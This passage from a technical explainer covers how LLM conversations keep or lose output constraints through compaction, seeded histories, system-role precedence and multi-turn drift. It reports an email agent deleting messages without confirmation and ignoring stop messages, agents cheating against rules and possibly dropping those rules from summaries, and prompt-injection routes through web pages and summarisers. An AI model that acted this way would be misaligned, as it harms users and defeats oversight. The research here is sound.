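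Some software shortens the history more selectively. An agent, a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools, collects large amounts of tool output, such as file contents and search results. It can replace old output with a short placeholder and keep the messages. This frees a lot of space and preserves the user's instructions, unless they arrived in a file.

### Compaction

After compaction, the model works from a summary, usually written by a language model. Whatever the compaction discarded "no longer reaches the LLM" (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

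In Anthropic's API, the summary replaces the messages it covers and goes at the front of `messages`. A rule in the `system` field survives because that field is outside the list. A rule in a user message, or in a system message later in the conversation, can be among the text that the summary replaces. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two options that help. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word, which protects a rule the user has just stated but not an older one. They can also write their own summarising prompt if the default drops something they need. That prompt replaces the default completely, so it must also ask for everything else the next turns require. If the API controls the timing, it summarises at 150,000 input tokens by default, far more than an ordinary chat contains.

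In OpenAI's API, an output format set with `text.format` can outlast one described in words. This setting makes a reply follow a JSON schema, and an application can change it partway through a conversation. After automatic compaction, OpenAI puts the setting's latest value directly after the summary. If the developer triggers compaction manually with an input item, the application has to add the setting again. A written instruction such as "Answer only in JSON" has no equivalent guarantee in either case, but it may survive because the compacted history can retain some messages unchanged. One sample result from OpenAI contains the user's request word for word next to the encrypted summary.

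#### The inbox that triggered compaction

The best-known loss of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She used OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home, to tidy her email. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, it deleted messages without asking for confirmation, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

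The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's explanation on his weblog. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost that instruction. The test inbox had apparently been too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful trials had not tested it.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a further comment in which Yue says she deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one and had not worked that part out. The agent also kept going while Yue sent it several messages over a few minutes telling it to stop. She sent those messages after the compaction, so the loss of the first instruction cannot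 explain why they had no effect. The account relies on Yue's own posts, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records it as her report.

#### Experiments on lost constraints

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the inbox incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and was instructed not to act until told to. The software compacted the history at 100,000 tokens. After that came a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of them.

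The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Across all 100 sessions, it dropped the instruction in 75 and kept it in 25, so the agent deleted email in 37% of the sessions without the instruction (28 of 75) and 8% of those with it (2 of 25). Summaries kept or dropped the instruction by chance, and those that kept it may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough that losing the instruction was probably the main cause of the deletions. The agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions without the instruction, so a developer who tests a few conversations after compaction could easily see no problem.

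Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent still broke the rule more often than before compaction, even though the rule was in the context. One likely reason is the summary. In a session that the paper reproduces, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional mail, which conflicts with the restated rule.

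Wang and colleagues then measured how often summaries keep a rule at all. They placed one of 15 constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens, usually in the first user message, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still contained it. On average the summaries kept 17%. Several conditions made a difference:

- **Length.** In tool-using conversations of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. It fell steadily as the histories grew, although the summaries stayed about the same length.
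- **Position.** Most summarising models kept a rule more often when it came late in the history. The request to summarise comes at the very end, and closeness to that request seems to help.
- **Emphasis.** The words "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summarising prompt and from 24% to 38% with another.
- **Method.** Keeping only the last five turns preserved an opening rule in at most 0.4% of cases, as one would expect.

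One of the study's five constraint types covers the text of the reply, so it is the closest match to an output constraint. With the open-weight summarisers, average retention was at most 36% for every type.

These figures come mainly from fairly small open models, and the researchers built many of the histories by joining separate conversations. A rule from the first conversation might well look irrelevant to a summariser by the hundredth. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and tasks that took hours. One task was to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. The first user message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarising prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

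Even so, the first summary lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a dropped rule cannot return. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73. This difference between models may explain part of the rise over time. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. If Claude compacted fewer times, the later averages come mostly from the GPT models, which drop more rules.

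In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating started before the first compaction, and they did not find that the missing rules caused it. They suggest that cheating may instead have led to the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule would be less likely to include it in its summary.

They also examined 44 real programming sessions between people and agents, with 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judging model. Summaries lost only 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can reread its own files to see what it was building, but an instruction about conduct often exists only in the conversation. The scores of the two models with million-token windows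 barely changed with the number of compactions, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal that instructions had been lost.

Part of the gap between the 81% and the 17% comes from counting different kinds of constraints. Wang and colleagues counted only constraints that leave the main task unchanged, while more than a third of the constraints in the programming sessions described the product itself. Of the comparable kinds, about 64% were kept in the real sessions. Stronger models and histories that stayed on one subject could plausibly explain much of the remaining gap. A rule such as "answer in JSON" in a conversation without files has the same weakness as the instructions about conduct, because nothing outside the history records it.

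Storing constraints separately from the summary works better than asking the summariser to preserve them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any constraint into a list. After compaction, the software added the list below the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. A model chose the compliant answer on 93% to 96% of test questions with the list and about 54% without it. A developer who knows the rule in advance doesn't need the extra model and can send the rule outside the compacted messages each time.

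### History that the developer writes

Stored history can include assistant turns written by the developer rather than the model. Anthropic's API accepts such turns for Claude, and an older Anthropic guide called them "synthetic assistant messages". A history that contains them is a seeded history.

In the simplest version, the first user message gives the instruction, an invented assistant message acknowledges it, and the real user's question comes third. For the planets application, the first message would ask for answers in JSON only. This arrangement suits models whose template has no system role. If the acknowledgement is "Understood, I will answer only in JSON", the history opens with an example of the wrong format, because that reply is prose. An acknowledgement such as `{"status": "ready"}` avoids the problem.

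Developers also seed a conversation with example exchanges. Two invented questions, each followed by a JSON object with the right field names, can convey a format that would take a paragraph to describe. An application may also seed a conversation with real history, by importing a transcript from another provider's model or by adding a summary of an earlier session, as Google suggests for Chrome.

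A seeded reply has to come before the last user message. An assistant message that comes last is a prefill, the start of a reply that the model continues. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject prefills with an error.

The main drawback is that a JSON rule in a seeded user message has no more authority than the user's later request for a plain-text answer. Anthropic therefore recommends the system role for any instruction that should hold even if the user asks for something different.

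The model can also mistake seeded turns for real conversation. If an example exchange concerns Neptune, the model may later treat Neptune as something the user asked about. Compaction could make this worse by recording the example in the summary as a real event. The developer also pays for the invented turns as input with every request, and anyone who reads the logs may have trouble telling them from real ones. Putting the examples in the system instruction and labeling them as examples removes the ambiguity but loses the realism that makes seeded turns effective.

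Anthropic's single-turn system messages don't work in a seeded history. If an invented assistant turn and a user message follow such a message, it has already expired, so its text never reaches the model. A rule meant to be part of that history needs an ordinary system message.

### Who wrote the history?

A model cannot verify who wrote its history. If a database fault returns a reply from someone else's conversation, that reply carries the same assistant marker as one the model generated. If an application keeps the history in the user's browser and accepts it back without checks, the user can edit the assistant's past replies or add a system message.

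The check on Claude's reasoning blocks is a partial exception. The API runs this check, so the model can't use it to judge a message. The check detects changes to the text before a block, but it can't show who originally wrote that text, and a history typed by hand has no reasoning blocks to check.

The application therefore has to control which text gets which label. This is why Anthropic warns against pasting outside text into a system message, where it would gain "operator-level authority". Such text belongs in tool-result blocks.

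A summary can break this rule by accident. For example, an agent might read a web page that tells AI systems to recommend a certain product, and a custom summariser might write that the assistant should recommend it. If the application puts that summary in the system field, the web page's instruction gains the developer's authority, and nothing in the context shows where it came from. An attacker can also use compaction to remove a legitimate constraint. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an adversary who plants text that biases the summariser into deleting one. The final context then doesn't need to contain a forbidden instruction for the attack to work.

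Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a message history to also remove every later reasoning block, so Claude has to continue without that reasoning.

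## Does the system role make an instruction hold better?

Developers often move a format rule to the system role so that the model will stick to it. That could mean precedence, where the model follows the rule even when a user asks for something incompatible, such as 300 words when the developer's limit is 50. It could also mean persistence, where the model keeps following the rule when nothing conflicts with it, so that the thirtieth reply still has at most 50 words although no user has mentioned length. A model could follow a system instruction in every conflict and still, without a conflict, stop following it as soon as it would a user's instruction.

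*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, also treats persistence over time and precedence over other prompts as separate characteristics. Providers document precedence, but none promises persistence. Amazon comes closest, stating that Nova's system prompt carries over across all user turns, though this may only mean that the text stays in the context.

### How models learn to rank roles

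A model has to be trained to give one role's messages priority over another's. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from untrusted sources, which made the models easy to hijack. At OpenAI, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results.

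They built the training examples in two ways. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The trained model was much better at keeping its system message secret, and it also resisted kinds of attack that were not in the training data. But it sometimes refused harmless requests.

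Later work relies more on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which score the model's replies so that training can make the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with their system prompts. To earn its reward, the model being trained had to work out how the user prompt related to the system prompt.

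Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a short program can check, such as "Output must be valid JSON". A second model wrote messages designed to make it break the rule, tested them and revised them. The researchers define the correct behaviour precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. Then:

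- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets
- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the developer sets a 50-word limit. If the user asks for Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it should reply in Spanish using at most 50 words. If the user asks for 300 words, the model can't follow both, so it should keep to the 50-word limit.

Under this definition, the roles make no difference when instructions don't conflict. The acceptable replies are those that satisfy every instruction, and they would be the same if the user had set the word limit and the developer had asked for Spanish. A model could therefore meet the definition perfectly without following system instructions any longer than others.

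Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of this behaviour from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on multi-turn conversations with conflicting system and user instructions rose from 84% to 95%. Its ordinary chat replies got slightly worse, beating those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. Its method trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies and treats a violation as more serious when the broken instruction ranks higher.

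### Control Illusion

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether the system role wins in practice. They chose six pairs of rules that a program can check and that no single reply can satisfy together:

- English only, or French only
- all capital letters, or all lowercase
- at least 300 words, or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences, or fewer than five
- include the words "awesome" and "need", or avoid them
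- use the word "like" at least five times, or fewer than twice

They combined each pair with 100 tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and put each rule in the system message in turn, which made 1,200 prompts. In the plainest setup, the system message contained one rule, and the user message contained the task and the opposing rule. One variant repeated the task in the system message, and another added "You must always follow this constraint". The researchers also wrote a longer, more realistic version of every prompt.

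A program then sorted the replies into those that followed only the system rule, only the user's rule, or neither. A French text with an English translation would count as neither. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares that followed the system rule and the user's rule, the priority adherence ratio is *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂). If 20 of 100 replies follow the system rule, 60 follow the user's and 20 follow neither, *R*₁ is 20% but the ratio is 25%, because it leaves out replies that followed neither.

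The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the rule. The first three columns of figures are for the short prompts, and the last averages all three setups over the short and long prompts.

| Model | Rule alone, no conflict | System rule against user rule | The same, with added emphasis | Average under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
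| Llama 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

All six models could follow each rule on its own, but none reliably put the system rule first. The two OpenAI models did best, probably because they were trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. The system role generally had more effect on rules about language and letter case than on rules that require counting, such as word limits.

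The models also had biases that overrode the roles. All six tended to use lowercase, write more sentences and leave the keywords out. Qwen 7B had a strong bias towards fewer than 50 words, and Llama 8B had a bias towards more than 300. So when one model follows a 50-word limit, the limit's place in the system message may have little to do with it.

Geng and colleagues also put both rules in one user message and attributed them to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern. They report that these framings influenced the three models they tested more than the system role did. For Qwen, the ratio was 14.4% with system and user roles, 54.0% with the CEO framing and 65.8% when a majority of experts backed one rule. But the framing test varied the order of the rules, so a framing with no effect should give about 50%. The CEO framing therefore made hardly any difference to Qwen, although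 the expert majority did.

In the test of roles, by contrast, the user's rule always came after the system rule and alongside the task. A model that tends to follow the latest instruction would score badly even if it gave the system role some weight. The low scores show that developers could not rely on these models to keep a system rule when a user contradicted it, but the test did not measure how much of the failure came from the role.

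### Have newer models changed the picture?

The best 2026 models follow the system rule over a conflicting user request far more often. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations with system rules and user requests designed to break those rules. Rules about language, wording and structure held in 84.5% of conflicts on average. The rate was 97.9% for GPT 5.4 and 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 62.0% for the open-weight Qwen 3 235B.

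The scores are not directly comparable with those in *Control Illusion* because the rules and prompts differ. In particular, some of the system prompts told the model to ignore attempts to override them. When users asked directly for a violation, this instruction raised average compliance across all types of rule from 78.3% to 93.2%. Without it, GPT 5.4 kept the system rule in 98.4% of cases and Qwen 3 235B in 33.1%. A large model failed two thirds of these cases, so the test can't have been very easy, and GPT 5.4's score probably reflects a real improvement over GPT-4o.

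Models were weak at resisting competing format instructions in tool results, such as an instruction on a web page to answer in another language. They resisted only 49.8% of these on average, though Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tried to measure how much the role itself contributes. They used 41 pairs of opposing rules, mostly about format and style, on eight open-weight models. In one run the opposing rules were in the system and user messages. In a control run both were in the user message. The difference between the rates at which the model followed the first rule estimates what the system role adds:

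| Model | Effect of moving the first rule to the system role, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

Gemma 3 is a useful check because its template has no system role, so the effect should be close to zero. For the Llama models and Qwen2.5, moving the rule to the system role apparently made the models less likely to follow it.

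*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) suggests another reading of those negative figures. The study tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most of them with reasoning both on and off. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the first one won 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When they were in separate user messages, the first won only 23% to 63% of the time. Moving a rule from the user message to a system message also separates it from the conflicting instruction. That alone could make the rule win less often, so the Llama models may not have been responding to the system label at all. For the same reason, the positive figures for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss may understate the label's effect.

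Laddha and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem. They sent an instruction headed "Operator policy for this deployment" before the opposing message, either as a real system message (a developer message for gpt-oss) or as a user message. In tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a file location, every model in every reasoning mode followed the instruction less often when it was a real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. They report this result for actions rather than output formats, and they tested none of the leading proprietary models. Still, an open-weight model may give more weight to a user message labelled as policy than to an actual system message, so developers who run such models should test both.

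### What a label can do by itself

Chen and colleagues presented the same planted error under different role labels. To check whether their gains came simply from showing the model the error twice, they repeated the false claim inside Qwen2.5 72B's own reasoning. The model then named the error only 6.7 percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also put the second copy in different wrappers. Qwen2.5 72B named the error in 16.7% of runs with no second copy, 33.3% with the copy in square brackets, 40.0% with it inside a neutral tag and 70.0% with it inside a "memory" tag in a system message. The last increase can't all be due to the system role, because the tag's name changed too. When they kept the system role but replaced "memory" with a nonsense word, the model named the error less often.

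The system label worked best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task, and a plain user message worked best in the other five.

The experiment also tested whether the model would reject a labelled false statement, not whether it would keep following a format rule without comment in every reply. Even if a system label makes a model more likely to challenge a statement, it may not make an instruction hold for longer. The wording around the text could also matter more than the label. In a related test, one sentence telling the model to trust the memory without checking it raised the share of answers that adopted a false claim from 3.3% to 70%.

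Evidence from models' internals suggests that the difference between the system and user labels is often slight. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 open-weight models the same text as an assistant, user or system message and compared the resulting internal states. In 13 of the models, the assistant version stood apart from the other two. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the system and user versions halved from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between the assistant version and the others shrank by only 1%. *SysBench* (2024) similarly found no strict distinction in how much attention models gave the same text under the system and user labels. Neither comparison measures whether models follow instructions, but they give little reason to expect the label alone to keep a model following a format rule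 over thirty turns.

### Does a system instruction last longer when nothing conflicts?

Tests of a single reply show no consistent advantage for the system role. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' runs without a conflict, all eight models followed the rules at least 94% of the time in either role, so these runs could hardly have shown a difference between the roles.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The rules covered requirements such as word counts, required words and exact opening text. With 80 or more rules, no model followed every rule in either position. At 160 rules, two models followed more rules when they were in the system prompt, two followed more when they were in the user's message, and the fifth showed no difference.

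Some models have followed system instructions less well than user instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) moved checkable instructions between the two roles and concluded that models that follow them well in user messages don't necessarily do so in system messages. Training may have to cover the system role specifically. In a more extreme case, most speech models tested in *Style Amnesia* (2025) failed to follow speaking-style instructions in the system message even on the first turn, and a system instruction about speaking speed did no better than chance. The researchers put the instructions in user messages for their other experiments.

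Models can also follow system instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was given a system prompt to answer only in French. The user then asked in English for a new story chapter each turn, but never asked for an English reply. The share of replies in French was 90% on the first turn and 81% to 87% on later turns, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. The system role didn't prevent the decline, but it may have slowed it, since there was no matching run with the rule in a user message for comparison.

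*One Battle After Another* (2025) compared long conversations with and without a system prompt that explained the task. Without the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's instruction-following score fell by about 9 points, while Llama 4's rose by about 2. The explanation helped Gemini, but it might have helped just as much in the first user message.

Precedence could plausibly help persistence indirectly. Long conversations often contain small conflicts, such as a user writing in English under a French-only rule or pasting in three paragraphs of prose under a JSON rule, and a model with strong hierarchy training might be less affected by them. But precedence also seems to weaken over several turns. *IHDec* (2026) tested a model with an extra built-in signal for the role of each piece of text. The model followed the system instruction less often in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges, and least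 often when the user had contradicted the instruction twice. The researchers largely blame the dialogue history, which reinforces the format the user asked for.

None of these studies runs the comparison that would settle the question. For the planets application, it would look like this:

1. Put "Answer only in JSON" in the system message in half of the conversations, and at the start of the first user message in the other half.
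2. Use a model whose template keeps system text at the beginning, so that the rule is in nearly the same position both times.
3. Ask the same thirty questions, none of which mentions format, and let the model's own replies build up in the history.
4. Compare the share of valid JSON at each turn.

If both groups follow the rule equally well at first and the user-message group declines faster, the system role improves persistence. If one group is worse from the first reply and the gap stays the same, the role affects how well the model follows the rule but not how long it keeps following it. Developers don't yet have good evidence that the system role alone will make a format rule last.

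### What developers still gain

Putting the developer's rules in the system role separates them from the user's messages and keeps them in one place, where colleagues can find and change them. With models that reliably prioritize system messages over user messages, it also preserves the developer's output format when a user asks for a different one.

Putting an instruction in the system role also helps with prompt caching, because the system message normally opens the context and rarely changes. The saving comes from the position and the unchanged text rather than the role label, so starting every first user message with the same text could achieve some of it.

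A rule in a separate system field also stays in place when the messages are truncated or compacted, which may explain some reports that models follow rules for longer in the system role. A developer who sees this improvement after moving a rule can check whether the old version was still reaching the model when the replies went wrong.

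## Do models stop following output constraints as conversations grow?

Suppose a model breaks a JSON rule in 3% of its replies, however long the conversation has lasted. Over 30 replies, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. If the first failure comes on the twentieth reply, the developer may conclude that the length of the conversation caused it, although the failure rate never changed. To show that compliance falls as conversations grow, researchers have to measure how often a model follows a rule at each turn, across many conversations, with the rule in the context throughout.

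### An early test with two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, did this with two copies of one chatbot talking to each other. One copy played the user and the other the assistant, and each had its own system prompt. In one example, the assistant's prompt was "Always reply in French" and the user's told it to be very happy. The test had three steps:

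1. The user copy opened with a stock question, such as one about celebrity culture, and the two copies talked for eight rounds. A round is one message from each.
2. The researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and had the assistant answer that instead.
3. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French rule, the score was the probability that the answer was in French, according to a language-detection library.

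The assistant got the same probe at every round, so a harder question could not explain a lower score later. The probe and its answer did not stay in the conversation, so one measurement could not affect the next.

The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, which covered answer formats, multiple-choice replies, languages, characters and facts to remember. Some probe questions encouraged the model to break its instruction. For example, when a chatbot had to be joyful, one question asked about its most disappointing experience.

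In 200 conversations with another copy of itself, Llama 2 70B, a chat model from Meta, gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen and could only have inferred from the messages. The researchers repeated the test with the other copy's system prompt left empty and concluded that the competing instructions had not caused the drift. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more closely, but its adherence still fell by 10%.

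Every input to the model began with the system prompt, so this was drift, not instruction loss. Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the prompt weakened as the conversation grew, and they tried repeating the prompt as one remedy. They also tested GPT-3.5 with the instruction in the system role and with it at the start of the first user message. This is close to the comparison needed to tell whether a rule lasts longer in the system role, but they report a single figure for the drop and do not discuss any difference between the two placements.

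### Fifty turns

Both of those models are long out of date, and eight rounds is a short conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,400 conversations with 50 user messages each. It reports results for ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

The constraints came from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. The researchers kept a constraint only if it made sense for most tasks, if models did not already follow it by default, and if several AI judges usually agreed on whether a reply followed it. That left 1,446 constraints, including "Present facts in bullet point form", a ban on the word "and", and a rule to answer in JSON with five named keys.

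Each simulated user had a persona and asked 50 questions that such a person might ask over a day. A user message set the constraint, with wording such as "In every reply, abide by this rule". The questions did not depend on earlier answers, and the user never complained about a broken rule or asked for anything that contradicted it. The repeated contradictions that did the most damage in *IHDec* therefore could not have caused any decline here.

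A reply counted as correct only if it followed every constraint in force at that turn. The researchers varied how the user introduced the constraints:

| How the user gives the constraints | Average drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One in the first message | 26 |
| Three in the first message | 38 |
| One at a time, with a new one replacing it every ten turns | 23 |
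| One in the first message, then a second and a third later | 63 |
| Up to three, added or replaced at random points | 27 |

An AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored the replies. In a separate test, it correctly classified 88% of the answers that followed a constraint and 99% of those that broke one, so its scores somewhat understate how often models comply. The judge was given only the reply and the constraint, without the conversation, so it should have been about as strict at turn 1 as at turn 50, and its errors are unlikely to have produced the decline.

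In their abstract, Canaverde and colleagues report much smaller drops: more than 11% with one constraint, over 40% with several, and more than 9% when constraints change at random. These roughly match the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, which lost 10.5, 40 and 9 points. The average losses across all eleven models are about 26, 63 and 27 points, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily mistake the best model's results for typical ones.

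The models differed widely. This table gives each one's drop in percentage points between the first and last turns. The last column gives the average length and standard deviation, in thousands of tokens, of conversations with one constraint.

| Model | One constraint | Three at once | Three, added every ten turns | One, replaced every ten turns | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 25 ± 19 |
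| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 40.0 | 11.5 | 34 ± 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 23.0 | 42 ± 37 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.0 | 30.5 | 65.5 | 21.5 | 36 ± 33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 7.5 | 39 ± 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 72.0 | 18.0 | 28 ± 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.0 | 54.0 | 81.0 | 14.5 | 31 ± 18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.5 | 23.5 | 67.5 | 35.5 | 61 ± 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 | 45.5 | 95 ± 50 |
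| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 19.0 | 31 ± 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 44.5 | 27 ± 12 |

With 200 conversations of each kind, GLM's drop of 4.5 points is a net change of nine conversations and could be partly chance. Gemma 3 4B's drop of 54.5 points is too large to be explained by chance.

The 63-point drop overstates the effect of length, because it compares a reply under one constraint at turn 1 with a reply under three at turn 50. Accuracy fell visibly each time the user added a constraint. When all three constraints were present from the start, accuracy dropped by an average of 38 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of 50 turns on a model following three constraints. After the third constraint was added, models given the constraints one at a time still did worse than those given all three at the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble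 retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones.

#### A new rule works late in a conversation

When the user replaced a constraint ("Forget all constraints provided earlier"), average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore did not in itself stop these models from following a rule they had just received.

But accuracy often fell faster after a rule was replaced than it had at the start. In the conversations where the rule changed every ten turns, the last rule arrived at turn 41, and by turn 50 accuracy was 23 points below its first-turn level. With a rule given in the first message, accuracy fell 26 points, but over 49 turns. A rule that arrives late may therefore need checking sooner than one given at the start. By turn 41, the history contains forty replies written under other rules, which may work against the new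 one.

### Was the rule still in the context?

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest part of the history. In conversations with a single constraint, the dropped part includes that constraint, and failures caused by its removal would count in the same benchmark score as drift.

This could have affected gpt-oss-120b in particular. Its conversations with one constraint averaged 95,000 tokens, and one standard deviation above that is 145,000. Most of the models tested have context windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The researchers report that some models ran out of room in certain cases, but do not say how many conversations were affected.

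Truncation can't explain most of the decline, though. Gemma 3 27B lost 40 points even though its conversations averaged only 31,000 tokens. When constraints changed at random, every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns, so the window should still have contained it. The average drop was 27 points there too, and gpt-oss-120b lost 41. When a new constraint arrived every ten turns, gpt-oss-120b lost 45.5 points, more than it lost with one constraint from the start. If truncation had been its main problem, it should have followed the more recent constraints better.

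Another check is to ask the model what its rule is. A model can recall a rule correctly and still fail to apply it in its reply, so *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) scores recall and compliance separately. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tests the same gap over several turns, in conversations where a model develops ideas under fixed requirements.

At the end of a failed conversation, a developer can also ask the model to state its format rule. A correct answer suggests that the rule reached the model, though the model could have inferred it from its own earlier replies.

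### Number of constraints against length

Xu, Chen and colleagues reported in *COMPLEXIF* (November 2026) that conversation length had no detectable effect on whether models followed constraints. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,245 conversations with four to ten user messages and one to three constraints. The first constraint was always in the opening message, and any others came later. Stronger models had written the earlier assistant replies in advance. The model being tested wrote only the last reply, and a program checked it against every constraint.

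In one test conversation, the user asks for a poem in which an explanation follows every quoted phrase. The third message adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. The fourth asks for a more elegant version and mentions neither rule. Claude Opus 4.6 had clearly not forgotten either rule, since it followed the older one and got two of the three links between sentences right. It still failed the task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

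Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. The average across all 14 models was 25.1%. The results depended heavily on the number of constraints (all figures are percentages):

| Constraints | Tasks passed, average | Individual constraints met, average | Tasks passed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tasks passed, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 59.3 | 40.7 |
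| 2 | 20.5 | 40.1 | 42.5 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 37.6 | 31.6 | 15.3 |

As the number of constraints grew, the share that models met did not fall, but models became more likely to miss at least one. If a model meets each constraint with probability *q*, and its failures are independent, it meets all *k* of them with probability *q*ᵏ. In tasks with three constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of the individual constraints. By this formula it would pass 0.605³, or about 22%, of these tasks, but it passed 31.6%. Xu and colleagues found that every model passed more tasks than the formula predicts, which they attribute to failures clustering in tasks where every constraint is hard to meet.

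The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary application. If a model follows each format rule 95% of the time and failures are independent, it will follow all the rules in about 86% of its replies when there are three, and in about 60% when there are ten. A developer who adds rules one at a time over several weeks could mistake this for the model getting worse.

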